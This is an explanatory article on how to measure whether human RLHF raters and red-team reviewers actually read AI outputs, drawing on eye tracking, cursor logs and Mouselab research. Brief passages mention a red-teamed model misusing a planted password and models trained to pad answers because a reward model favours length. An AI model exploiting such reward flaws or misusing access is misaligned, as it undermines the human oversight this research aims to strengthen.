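# Measuring how closely human raters and reviewers examine AI outputs

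## What counts as scrutiny, and why can a label not show it?

Developers of AI models depend on people to judge what the models write. Paid raters compare answers, and developers use their choices to train the next version of a model. Reviewers read the records of safety tests and decide whether a model behaved dangerously. In both jobs the person submits only a short label, a click on one of two answers or a grade on a scale. Developers treat the label as evidence that someone examined the text, but it doesn't show whether anyone did. The methods for finding out come from psychology, where researchers have long recorded eye movements, mouse movements, response times and spoken thoughts to study how people reach decisions.

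### Two jobs that depend on reading

Developers use the raters' work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. First, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which produces a preference label. A second model, the reward model, then learns from many such labels to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, developers adjust the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

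The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The formula's only input from the rater is which answer won, so a choice made after ten minutes of checking moves the scores by the same amount as one made after a glance.

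Red-team reviewers read longer material. A red team tries to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it to give instructions for a weapon, or by leaving a password where a model that can run commands might misuse it. A reviewer then reads the transcript of the exchange, including any commands the model ran, and decides whether the attack succeeded and how serious the result was. Developers use those decisions to choose what to fix and to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Ghafouri and colleagues count red-team harm ratings among the human judgments that people treat as ground truth because they assume a rating measures something stable.

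Rating and reviewing both go wrong when nobody has examined the text. If a rater never reaches the error in an answer, the reward model learns to favour a flawed answer. A reviewer who skims past the one command that mattered in forty pages will wrongly record that the model resisted the attack.

### Four steps that can fail separately

Scrutinizing an output takes four steps. A rater or reviewer must have the passage that decides the output's quality on the screen and look at it, understand it, check it against what she knows or against a source, and let what she finds affect her verdict.

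Suppose a user asks how to keep leftover rice, and a model answers:

> Cool the rice quickly and put it in the fridge within an hour. Eat it within a day. When you reheat it, make sure it is steaming hot all the way through. If the rice has stood on the counter overnight, reheating it this way makes it safe to eat. Do not reheat it more than once.

The fourth sentence is false, though the rest is ordinary kitchen advice. Some bacteria survive cooking, multiply in warm rice and produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy.

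Suppose four raters give identical labels, each preferring this answer to a duller one with no mistake in it. Anna stops reading after the third sentence because the advice so far seems sensible. Ben skims the fourth sentence, takes it for a repetition of the third, and doesn't notice that it is about rice from the night before. Carla understands the claim but doesn't look it up, because she knows heat kills bacteria and it sounds right to her. David once worked in a restaurant and knows the claim is false, but he had settled on this answer by the second sentence and chooses it anyway.

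In a case like David's, a rater who notices the error, weighs it and still finds the rival answer worse has met every requirement of scrutiny. The last step fails only if the rater gives the error no weight, and a label alone cannot show which happened. Extra questions can help a little. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) used a platform on which clinicians chose between two medical answers and also scored each answer on several criteria. In about 5,200 comparisons, the clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less harmless in 4.0% of votes, and an answer that was no more harmless than its rival in 46.0%. The 46.0% consists mostly of ties, in which harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either answer. The 4.0% is closer to David's case, although some of those clinicians may have had good reasons for their choice, such as better accuracy. Mouse records can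 also point to such cases. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) shows a rater lingering on a bizarre claim about mayonnaise and then choosing the answer that contained it.

Radiology researchers have split errors in this way for decades. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. The clinicians had never looked at about 30% of the nodules they missed. They had looked only briefly at another 25%, which the researchers classed as failures of recognition. They had looked at the remaining 45% for a long time or repeatedly, but still did not report them. The cut-off between a brief look and a long one was 600 milliseconds, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding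 and improving diagnostic interpretation*. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* warns that using one cut-off for every case may put errors in the wrong class, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

The radiologists' scheme also applies to text if we add a separate step for checking, because a reader can fully understand a false sentence without knowing the fact that would show it is false.

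Scrutiny also does not require reading everything. Wu and Wolfe report that looking at less of the image is a sign of growing expertise. In one study, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. Similarly, a rater who knows about food safety might go straight to the sentence about the counter.

### A rater who looks only at length

The raters so far made a mistake, but a rater who gets the right answer without reading is a harder case. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs and the shorter answer is better in the other 30. One rater picks the longer answer every time without reading anything and is right 70 times. Another reads and checks every pair, finds some of them difficult, and is also right 70 times, so their accuracy doesn't show which of them read the answers.

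The usual fallback is to measure agreement between raters. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) defines this as how far several people apply the same labels to the same items, and treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible results. Two raters who look only at length will agree on all 100 pairs. Two careful raters will also agree on all 100 if both get the same 30 pairs wrong, but if their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). So either kind of rater can produce perfect agreement, and when their agreement rates differ, the raters who look only at length have the higher one.

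Correcting for chance does not make agreement a good measure of scrutiny. The correction removes the agreement that random clicking would produce, but two people who use the same shortcut are not clicking at random. With the answers on random sides of the screen, the corrected score would be 1.0 for the length-only pair and 0.16 for the careful pair with independent mistakes. Asking the same question twice would not catch a length-only rater either, because a text has the same length every time. It does catch some bad data, such as a rater Ghafouri and colleagues found who had scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

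Developers have relied on checks of this kind. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Agreement with the researchers below 75% counted against a candidate. The length-only rater, with 70% agreement, would narrowly fail, but she would pass if the longer answer were the better one in 80% of the screening batch.

One might ask why it matters, if both raters are right equally often. The reason lies in what their labels teach.

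| Rater | Right when the longer answer is better (70 pairs) | Right when the shorter answer is better (30 pairs) | Right in total | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at length | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 times |
| Careful, with mistakes unrelated to length | 49 | 21 | 70 | 58 times |

A reward model can predict every label in the upper row by counting words, so training on those labels does not push it to learn anything else. Developers who then train a model against it will get longer answers. Once padding is common, length is no longer a good guide to quality. In a new batch where the longer answer is better in only 40 pairs, the length-only rater is right 40 times, while the careful rater may still be right about 70 times.

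Checking her labels on the 30 pairs in the table where her shortcut fails would catch her, but only if somebody knows which answers are better and has guessed the shortcut. Catching a rater who favors a confident tone or neat formatting would require a different set of pairs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, ran something close to this test on practising lawyers. They had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked the lawyers to compare them in pairs. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers picked it 66.9% of the time. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers then regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one and asked the same lawyers again. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

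A rater who looked only at length would have dropped from nearly 100% to zero, so the lawyers were also judging by something else. On the simple assumption that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance. This estimate doesn't show how closely the lawyers read, because the regenerated documents may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words. A lawyer who read every line and one who looked only at length could both have switched. Yang and colleagues make the same point, and they caution that high agreement may mean only that raters rely on the same surface cues.

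A rater who judges only by length is an exaggeration, and it is unclear how closely ordinary raters resemble one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a weak relation between an answer's length and its chance of being chosen. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF strongly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the labels. These findings are compatible, and together they mean that a small amount of lazy judging could have a large effect on the trained model.

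### Process tracing

Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to explain how people choose between gambles, flats or consumer goods. For a long time they studied only the choices. But Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011) point out in *The role of process data in the development and testing* that a single choice can fit many theories, so researchers often cannot tell from the choice which theory is right. In the 1970s researchers began to record what people did before choosing. John Payne pioneered the information board in 1976, in which participants open envelopes containing facts about each option while the researcher notes which ones they open and in what order. He also asked participants to think aloud while doing so.

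This approach, called process tracing, can overturn a theory that seems to fit people's choices. The priority heuristic, a proposed rule of thumb for choosing between gambles, implies that people inspect a gamble's minimum outcome more often and for longer than its maximum. Johnson and colleagues recorded what people inspected and found that the records largely contradicted the rule.

*Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines process-tracing data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations". It also covers heart rate and brain imaging, but four kinds of measure are practical for people who judge text at a desk. Eye tracking uses a camera to record where a person looks and for how long. Cursor and click records show what the person points at, uncovers, scrolls to or opens. Response times measure how long the person takes to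 reach a verdict after the material appears. Explanations are the person's own account of the judgment, spoken during the work or written afterward.

### Validity and reactivity

Any of these measures invites two questions, and a good answer to one is no answer to the other.

A measure is valid if it tracks the step it is supposed to track. If an eye tracker places Ben's gaze on the fourth sentence, that is good evidence that he looked at it, much weaker evidence that he understood it, and almost no evidence that he knew whether it was true. Researchers commonly assume that a fixation, a pause of the eye on one spot, shows that the mind is processing what is there, but the 2017 survey by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describes that assumption as still under critical examination. Inferring a mental process from a trace that often accompanies it is called reverse inference, and most overclaiming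 about scrutiny takes this form.

Asking people does not easily solve the problem, even for the first step. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which participants viewed a scene for three seconds and then, on some trials, clicked on twelve places they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked. A rater who sincerely says she read the whole answer may likewise be reporting what a sensible person would have done.

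Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. Anna, who normally stops after three sentences, might well read all five with a camera pointed at her. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues treat reactivity as part of what they call distortion risk. People may behave differently because a camera or microphone is present, because the format of the information changes their strategy, or because the setting is unnatural. For most methods, the researchers add, nobody has systematically studied the size of the distortion.

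The two problems can occur separately. A server timestamp doesn't change how anyone works, but it is very little evidence of reading. An eye tracker could correctly show that Anna read to the end on Tuesday, when she knew about it, and still give a false picture of her work during the rest of the week. A researcher who records a few sessions wants to draw conclusions about the unrecorded ones, and reactivity makes those conclusions unreliable. Reactivity matters less to an employer who records every session, provided the effect lasts, because the labels then come from people who did read to the end.

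## What can eye tracking show about how a rater reads?

Eye tracking is best at showing whether the rater looked at the deciding passage at all. A good recording could show with fair confidence that Anna never reached the sentence about rice on the counter. Ben skimmed that sentence, and how much a recording could show about his reading depends on how closely what readers look at matches what they are thinking about.

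### From a camera image to a fixation

Most modern eye trackers are cameras used with an infrared lamp. The lamp makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and software locates that reflection and the centre of the pupil in every frame. As the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the reflection, which lets the software work out the direction of gaze. Eyes differ, so the tracker is first calibrated for each person, who looks at a series of dots while the software matches images of the eye to known places on the screen. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, distinguish calibration from validation, in which the person looks at targets again so that the operator can check how good the calibration was.

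The tracker produces a stream of samples, each with a time, a position on the screen and a pupil size. A laboratory machine can take 1,000 samples a second, so a fixation (a pause of the eye) lasting a fifth of a second yields 200. A reading researcher writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Examining the assumptions underpinning eye-tracking research* likes to show students this raw output because the samples behind a single fixation are "surprisingly messy".

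Software must group the samples into fixations and saccades, the fast jumps between fixations. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that counts a movement as a saccade if the eye turns faster than 30 degrees per second and also exceeds set limits for acceleration and distance. Changing the settings can change the number and length of fixations in the same recording, so Hooge and colleagues ask researchers to report the settings they used.

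Finally, the software assigns each fixation to a word or to an area of interest, a region the researcher marked out, such as a sentence or a whole answer. For a single line of text, the software needs only the fixation's horizontal position and the width of the letters. With several lines, the estimated gaze position can drift up or down during the session, so the software may assign a fixation to the wrong line.

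Suppose Ben's eyes land on the word "overnight" for 220 milliseconds, shift to another spot in the word for 180, move on, and come back later for 250. His first-pass time on the word, which reading researchers usually call gaze duration, is 400 milliseconds, the sum of the fixations before his eyes first left it. His dwell time is 650 milliseconds because it includes the return. Researchers call a return to earlier text a regression. If his eyes had jumped over the word on the first pass, it would count as skipped, although some studies use that term only for words the reader never fixates.

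*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 Finnish readers skipped words of fewer than five letters more than 75% of the time, whether or not they were paying attention. Word coverage, the share of words on which the gaze rested for some minimum time, should therefore fall well short of 100% even when someone has read a text properly. For example, a rater could read "Do not reheat it more than once" correctly even if her eyes skipped "not".

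### The eye-mind assumption

In their 1980 theory of reading, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter assumed that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it and keep looking at it for as long as they are processing it. If this eye-mind assumption held exactly, first-pass times would measure how long a reader thinks about each word.

Good evidence supports a looser version. Rayner and Duffy gave people sentences such as "The exhausted steward left the plane" and "The exhausted student left the plane". The two nouns are equally long, but "steward" is much rarer, and readers looked longer at the rarer words. Length cannot explain the difference, so something about recognising the word must affect when the eye moves on.

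The strict version fails partly because readers take in more than the word they are looking at. They can often identify the next word before their eyes reach it, which is one reason they skip so many words. Radach and Kennedy (2013), in *Eye movements in reading*, treat this spread of processing over neighbouring words as a central issue for models of reading. Crowding limits this spread. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, describe how an object that people easily recognise on its own becomes hard to recognise among similar ones. A page of text is full of similar shapes, so a rater is very unlikely to read a sentence several lines away from where she is looking.

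This makes the absence of gaze more informative than its presence. Hooge and colleagues argue that if someone never looks near the logo on a billboard, we can be confident that she did not consciously notice it. Looking at something is weaker evidence of noticing it, because people in search experiments sometimes look straight at the target, carry on searching and only later come back to it. Anna's missing fixations are therefore stronger evidence against her than Ben's brief ones are in his favour.

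Readers may also still be thinking about what they have read after their eyes have moved on. They usually pause longer on the last word of a clause or sentence, and a common explanation is that they are fitting together earlier words. Carla might still be wondering about heat and bacteria while her eyes rest on the sentence after the false one, and a sentence-by-sentence record would count that time toward the wrong sentence. Adding up the time over a whole paragraph removes most of this error but loses the detail an auditor probably wanted.

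### Reading while the mind wanders

Mind wandering is a more serious problem for the assumption that readers are thinking about the words they look at, since their eyes keep moving over the text while they think about something else. Researchers tried to imitate this by asking people to pretend to read lines made up only of the letter z. The researchers disagreed about how closely the eye movements resembled those of reading, and nobody knew what the participants were actually doing.

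Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, studied lapses of attention that occurred naturally. Four students read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in front of an eye tracker, over 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. They pressed a key whenever they noticed that they had been "zoning out", and every two to four minutes a prompt asked whether they were doing so at that moment. The students caught themselves 90 times and answered yes to 53 of 606 prompts. They still got 81% of the comprehension questions right, where guessing would have given 25%.

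The researchers compared the period before each lapse with the period before prompts at which the students said they had been paying attention. They used six windows, ranging from the last 2.5 seconds to the last two minutes. In every window of 10 seconds or more, first-pass times were longer before lapses that the students noticed themselves. Before lapses that were found only through a prompt, first-pass times were reliably longer in just two of the six windows.

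Word frequency also seemed to lose some of its influence, but the result is less clear than later summaries suggest. Hooge and colleagues report that word frequency had no effect on first-pass time during mindless reading. The original tables show no significant effect in the last 2.5 or 5 seconds before a prompt revealed a lapse, but they show a significant effect in all four longer windows, with a larger estimated size than in attentive reading. The students may still have been attentive for part of those longer windows; Reichle and colleagues say that they cannot tell. The analyses of these lapses also had only about a tenth as many data points as those of attentive reading, so they could easily have missed a real effect in the short windows.

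Later studies support part of the finding. Foulsham and colleagues had 31 students read single sentences containing a rare or a common word, and again found no effect of word frequency on first-pass time when the students said their minds had wandered. In a task closer to a rater's job, Schad and colleagues inserted errors into stories and treated a missed error as a sign of mindless reading. Fixations before the missed errors were not longer than usual. For long words, the effect of frequency shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that attention to a text fades gradually.

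Mézière and colleagues then pooled 16 datasets and compared 11 measures. Two differed reliably between attentive reading and mind wandering:

| Measure | Datasets | Change when the mind wanders | Size in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words never fixated | 7 | More | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.40) |
| Fixations per word | 4 | Fewer | 0.90 (0.30 to 1.50) |
| First-pass time | 8 | No reliable change | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |

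The large figure for fixations per word is somewhat suspect. Two of the four datasets behind it come from one study of schoolchildren, in which experts decided when a child's mind was wandering by looking at plots of the child's eye movements. Because the study used eye movements to define mind wandering, it is not independent evidence that eye movements reveal it. Both datasets are also among the seven behind the result for skipped words.

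### Word difficulty as a check on attention

The pooled result for first-pass time suggests that people whose minds wander spend about as long on each word as people who are paying attention. Flagging raters with short dwell times could therefore miss careless ones, and it would also flag experts who read quickly and miss nothing.

The link between fixation times and word difficulty is a better sign of attention. Attentive readers, fast or slow, look longer at rare or awkward words. A rater who looks at common words for as long as rare words of the same length probably isn't processing them much, even if she spends a long time on the page. The words that attentive readers skip should also be mostly short and common.

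Mézière and colleagues found this weakening in their own 56 readers, but it was small. In their statistical model, the effect of word frequency on skipping fell by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36, when readers' minds wandered, and the effect of word length fell by about a seventh. They could not pool results from the other studies because too few had reported such effects. The reasoning behind the check is therefore sound, but its usefulness for judging an individual rater is still uncertain.

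The amount of text also limits what eye tracking can show. Suppose, for illustration, that an attentive rater spends 30 milliseconds longer on rare words than on common ones of the same length, and that her first-pass times vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 120 milliseconds. With *n* words of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 120 × √(2/*n*). She would have to read about 128 words of each kind for the 30-millisecond difference to equal two standard errors, and the whole rice answer has only 57 words. Showing that the difference has halved between the morning and the afternoon would take about 1,000 words of each kind from each period. A developer could use this measure to compare long stretches of a rater's work, but not to decide whether she read a single answer.

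Programs that combine many gaze measures detect mind wandering somewhat better than chance. The studies that Mézière and colleagues cite report accuracies between 59% and 74%. Even the most accurate program would misjudge about one case in four, which is too many for a decision about someone's pay.

### Ways to get a false result

Orquin and Holmqvist (2018) list threats to the validity of eye-movement research, including unequally sized areas of interest, data loss and freedom in choosing measures. Each can mislead an auditor who uses eye tracking to study how raters read text on a screen.

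If one answer has 60 words and the other 180, a rater who reads both at the same pace will spend 75% of her time on the longer one, and her dwell times would seem to show a strong interest in it. Dividing dwell time by the number of words fixes this, though the average could still hide that she stopped halfway. The borders of an area of interest also matter, because a tight border misses fixations that land just outside it and a loose one includes fixations that belong to the neighbouring text. Hooge and colleagues note in their 2026 guide that the exact size hardly matters when there is empty space between objects, because people seldom look at empty space. A designer could therefore make the measurements more robust by leaving wide gaps between the answers.

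Data loss is a particular problem because it can look like the most convincing evidence of carelessness. A tracker may lose the eye when a rater blinks, turns her head or looks down so that her eyelashes cover the pupil. If this happens mostly while she is reading the bottom of the page, she will seem not to have read it. Before concluding that Anna stopped after three sentences, an auditor would have to check that the tracker was still producing valid samples when she supposedly stopped.

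Poor recordings can also distort comparisons between people. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of children whose fixations seem to get shorter as they grow older. Trackers record young children less precisely and lose more of their data, which can change the estimated fixations even when the children's eye movements are the same. Two raters' fixations could appear to differ for the same reason.

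Freedom to choose measures may be the hardest threat for outsiders to notice. The studies that Mézière and colleagues reviewed each used between one and 80 gaze measures, and there was no standard length for the period they analysed. An auditor who tries 11 independent measures at the usual 5% level has a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. Real gaze measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but trying several time windows raises it again. Hooge and colleagues advise researchers to consider correcting for the number of measures and to avoid reporting only the ones that worked.

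The 2025 guide by Hooge and colleagues also recommends recording how well people perform the task, which is difficult in preference labelling. When people choose the food they would rather have, there is no right answer, so the researcher cannot easily tell whether they compared the ingredients or just took the bigger packet. A rater's choice between two answers often presents the same problem. Hooge and colleagues advise students to turn their question into a search task if they can, because a search has a target that people either find or miss. For a rater, the target could be a planted error. Gaze records would then help to separate raters who never looked at the error from those who looked at it and still missed it.

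### Laboratory trackers and webcams

Most of the findings on reading come from laboratory equipment, often with a chin rest to keep the head still. Niehorster and colleagues put the typical error of the video trackers in their own laboratory at about 0.5 degrees. To see what that means for text, take a viewing distance of 60 centimetres and lines 6 millimetres apart, which is fairly ordinary for a web page. The distance on the screen is 60 centimetres multiplied by the tangent of the error:

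| Error | Distance on the screen | Lines of text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 5 mm | 0.9 |
| 1° | 10 mm | 1.7 |
| 2° | 21 mm | 3.5 |
| 4° | 42 mm | 7 |

Even the laboratory tracker can put a fixation on the wrong line if its vertical error exceeds 3 millimetres. Researchers avoid this by changing the page. Mézière and colleagues used triple spacing, and the letters in the Austen study were about 3.5 millimetres wide. A developer who wanted reliable data on single sentences would probably have to make similar changes, so raters would see a page quite unlike their usual one.

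A webcam has no infrared lamp to make a sharp reflection, and a rater at home moves around in changing light. Niehorster and colleagues stress that any tracker's accuracy depends on such conditions as well as on the device, so no single error figure applies to all webcams. It is reasonable to assume an error of 2 to 4 degrees. In a narrow column the rice answer takes up about five lines, or 30 millimetres, so an error of 3 degrees could move a fixation from its first line to just below its last. With a webcam, nobody could tell whether Anna had read the fourth sentence.

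A webcam could still make coarser measurements, such as roughly how long a rater looked at each of two side-by-side answers and how often she switched between them. If the centres of the answers are 15 centimetres apart, they are about 14 degrees apart in her view, so an error of 3 or 4 degrees will usually leave a fixation on the answer she was looking at. Researchers whose eye-tracking glasses had errors of 1.7 to 3.4 degrees faced a similar limit. They gave up trying to separate the eyes from the mouth of a person 1.5 metres away and treated the whole face as one area.

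The check based on word difficulty can't be done with raters at home, because it needs first-pass times on single words. To use it, a developer would have to bring raters into a laboratory, where they may not read as they normally do. In pilot work for the Austen study, Reichle and colleagues got the impression that people's minds wandered less in front of an eye tracker, because the equipment was new to them and recalibration kept interrupting them. They therefore followed four readers for many hours, long enough to get used to the equipment, instead of testing many readers once.

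## What can cursor and click records show, and do they change the task?

Raters at home already have a mouse and a browser, so a developer can record their cursor movements and clicks without sending them equipment. Some recording methods leave the page unchanged, while others hide the text until the rater uncovers it. Hiding the text makes the record more precise but also changes the rater's task.

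### Ordinary logs

A web page can log its scroll position, the size of the window, every click, and when the rater switches to another tab. Software can use the scroll position and window size to work out which lines were on the screen and for how long.

These logs are most useful for long material. Suppose a reviewer is given a forty-page transcript with 400 words on each page, and page 31 is on her screen for six seconds. Reading the whole page in that time would require 4,000 words a minute, more than ten times ordinary reading speed. She did not read the page, though she may have spotted a suspicious command while skimming. The log is nearly useless for the rice answer, because all 57 words fit on one screen. The fourth sentence was in view the whole time, so the log can't show that Anna stopped after the third.

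Clicks are more useful to an auditor when they open something. Opening a cited source or unfolding a command's output in a transcript is some evidence of checking, which eye movements over the answer itself can't provide. The lack of a click is weaker evidence that a rater didn't check, since she may already know the answer or look it up on her phone.

The position of the cursor on an ordinary page is harder to interpret. *An Exploration of Cursor tracking Data* (2015) lists three habits that earlier researchers had seen in people reading search results. The cursor may follow the eye along each line, follow it down the page, or mark a result of interest. Other readers leave the cursor in the margin. A cursor that moves steadily along a sentence is therefore some evidence of reading, but a still cursor is little evidence either way, because the rater could be reading closely or away from the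 desk. With eye tracking, the absence of gaze was stronger evidence than its presence.

Researchers can learn more from ordinary cursor and click logs by collecting them alongside eye tracking and modeling how the two relate. *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking* (2023) offers a dataset and models that use such logs to estimate which region of a page someone is reading. The accuracy of these estimates would still depend on whether raters at home use the mouse as the people in the laboratory did.

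Psychologists also use the cursor's path to study conflict between two options. Typically, a participant starts at the bottom of the screen and moves to a button in one of the upper corners. If the path bends toward the other button, researchers infer that the other option attracted her. *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* (Schoemann, O'Hora and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which small details of the set-up, such as whether participants had to click a button or just move onto it, changed the size of the measured effects. The method also requires the hand to move while the person is still deciding. A rater who has read for two minutes has usually made up her mind before she reaches for the button, so the path would reveal little about how she read.

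### Text that the cursor reveals

Wilcox and colleagues (2024) introduced Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR), which blurs all the text except a small area around the tip of the cursor. People read by moving this clear area over the words, and software converts the cursor's positions into a reading time for each word. Readers can skip words and go back. *Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian* notes that other browser-based methods do not allow this. In self-paced reading, for example, the reader presses a key to see each new word.

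The resulting measures resemble those from an eye tracker, but they record hand movements. For example, *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) uses "first-pass reveal time", the time a person spends uncovering a word on the first pass.

Popescu and Nisioi (2025), in *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, set the spotlight at 102 pixels, placed the lines 55 pixels apart and recorded the cursor 20 times a second. At that rate, a 220-millisecond pause on "overnight" produces four or five samples, while a laboratory eye tracker would produce 220. But each sample gives the cursor's exact position, without the drift that can make an eye tracker place a fixation on the wrong line. If Anna never moves the spotlight near the fourth sentence, she can't have read it.

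Wilcox and colleagues tested the method on English passages for which other researchers had already collected eye-tracking data. The times per word correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and better than self-paced reading times did. But different people produced the two sets of data, so the agreement is about which words take longer on average. It doesn't establish that one rater's cursor record would match her own eye movements.

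Wilcox and colleagues also saw readers switch between stopping the spotlight on individual words, much as the eye does, and sweeping it along the line, slowing down where the text was difficult. A sweep uncovers short words that the eye would probably have skipped, so cursor and eye-tracker measures of word coverage are not interchangeable.

A related tool, *MouseView.js*, has been compared more directly with eye tracking, though for looking at displays in general. In a laboratory test, 50 people used both methods, and the differences in dwell time that each measured were highly correlated. The tool captured voluntary exploration but not reflexive shifts of attention, so it would probably miss a rater's brief, reflexive glance at a bold heading.

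In *Attention and information acquisition*, Egner, Reimann and colleagues (2018) tested a mouse-click version with 64 images. They found a highly significant correlation with eye tracking, but its strength depended on the kind of image, and simple pictures of people or animals gave the best results. A page of text is very different from such pictures. The lead author also founded an advertising-research company.

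Webcams are too inaccurate for the word-difficulty check, but revealed text can supply times for single words from a rater's home. The Romanian study had only five readers and no eye tracker, but all five spent longer on long words and less time on common ones. For one reader Popescu and Nisioi analysed in detail, time on a word had a correlation of 0.58 with its length and −0.53 with its frequency.

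The effect of length is partly mechanical, because a cursor moving at constant speed takes longer to cross a longer word, even if the person sweeps the spotlight over the text without reading. Word frequency is a better test of reading if the analysis holds length constant. In a regression that did, common words still took less time, and each extra bit of surprisal (a measure of how unpredictable a word is in its context) added about 16 milliseconds. Someone who swept over the text without reading would not slow down for unexpected words.

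The five readers averaged between 436 and 604 milliseconds per word. If they skipped no words, they read roughly 100 to 140 words a minute, which is slow for ordinary adult reading. They answered 81% to 92% of yes-or-no comprehension questions correctly. De Langis and colleagues also used blurred text in their study of preference labelling. They told raters to read as normally as possible, but the raters still had the extra work of moving the spotlight.

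Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of scrutiny. De Langis and colleagues discarded any visit to a word that lasted less than 160 milliseconds or more than four seconds. The lower limit removes words that the cursor only crossed, and the upper limit is meant to remove moments of distraction. But if Carla had stopped for five seconds on "safe to eat" and wondered whether it was true, the rule would have deleted that pause, and the word might then have counted as unread. An auditor would do better to keep long pauses and analyse them separately.

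### Boxes that open one at a time

The most intrusive design hides all the information until the person uncovers it. Mouselab does this with a computer version of Payne's information board, using covered cells on a screen in place of envelopes. Each row might stand for an attribute and each column for an option. A cell opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so the software records which facts a person saw, in what order and for how long. In some versions a cell stays open after a click, so the software doesn't record later looks at it.

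Researchers often summarise the order with a search index:

(within-option moves − within-attribute moves) ÷ (within-option moves + within-attribute moves)

The index runs from 1, for someone who only moves between facts about the same option, to −1, for someone who only compares options on one attribute at a time. Suppose a person choosing between flats A and B opens seven cells in this order: A's rent, A's size, A's commute, B's commute, B's rent, A's rent, B's size. Three of the six moves stay within a flat and two stay within an attribute. The last move changes both, so it doesn't count. The index is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.2.

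The shape of the table makes moves within one flat more likely, so a positive index doesn't by itself show a preference for studying one flat at a time. From any cell, a random jump can reach two other cells for the same flat but only one for the same attribute, so random search would average (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.33. The person in the example scored below that, which if anything suggests a preference for comparing flats on one attribute. Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) accounted for the table's shape by simulating 10,000 random searches for each participant and choice. The average index from these simulations ranged from −0.03 to 0.62.

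The index also discards a lot of information. Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, point out that quite different strategies can give the same value, and they recommend reporting how often people moved between every pair of cells. To use either measure on two written answers, a developer would have to divide the answers into matching parts, such as the sentences in each that deal with reheating. A rater who read one answer to the end and then the other would score close to 1 on the index, however carefully she read.

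Opening a cell also doesn't show that its contents affected the choice. Reisen and colleagues asked 37 students to choose mobile phones and then describe their decision rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it. The researchers could analyse the rules of 31 students. In two thirds of the trials, these students opened at least one more cell about a phone after their own rule had eliminated it. They may have been curious, or they may not have described quite the rule they used.

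### Does hiding information change decisions?

Lohse and Johnson (1996) compared Mouselab with an eye tracker, using choices between apartments and choices between gambles. They estimated that reading one item takes 1.19 seconds with Mouselab and 0.23 seconds with eye tracking, a difference of about 19 seconds over 20 items. Choosing between gambles took roughly 1.4 to 2 times as long with Mouselab.

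Ten measures, including the final choices, differed significantly between eye tracking and Mouselab. People using the eye tracker looked at items more often and returned to them more, but they saw a smaller share of the information and spread their attention less evenly. Those using Mouselab searched more systematically but chose less accurately between gambles, especially when the task was demanding, so an orderly search record doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

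Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast reached a milder conclusion. In their second experiment, 27 students chose one of four phones or none, 12 times with Mouselab and 12 times with an eye tracker. Calibration problems left usable gaze data for only 20 of them.

| Measure | Mouselab | Eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 36.7 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Looks at cells, including repeats | 22.4 | 41.8 |
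| Share of cells seen at least once | 59% | 63% |
| Looks that returned to a cell already seen | 27% | 57% |
| Students who searched mainly by attribute | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

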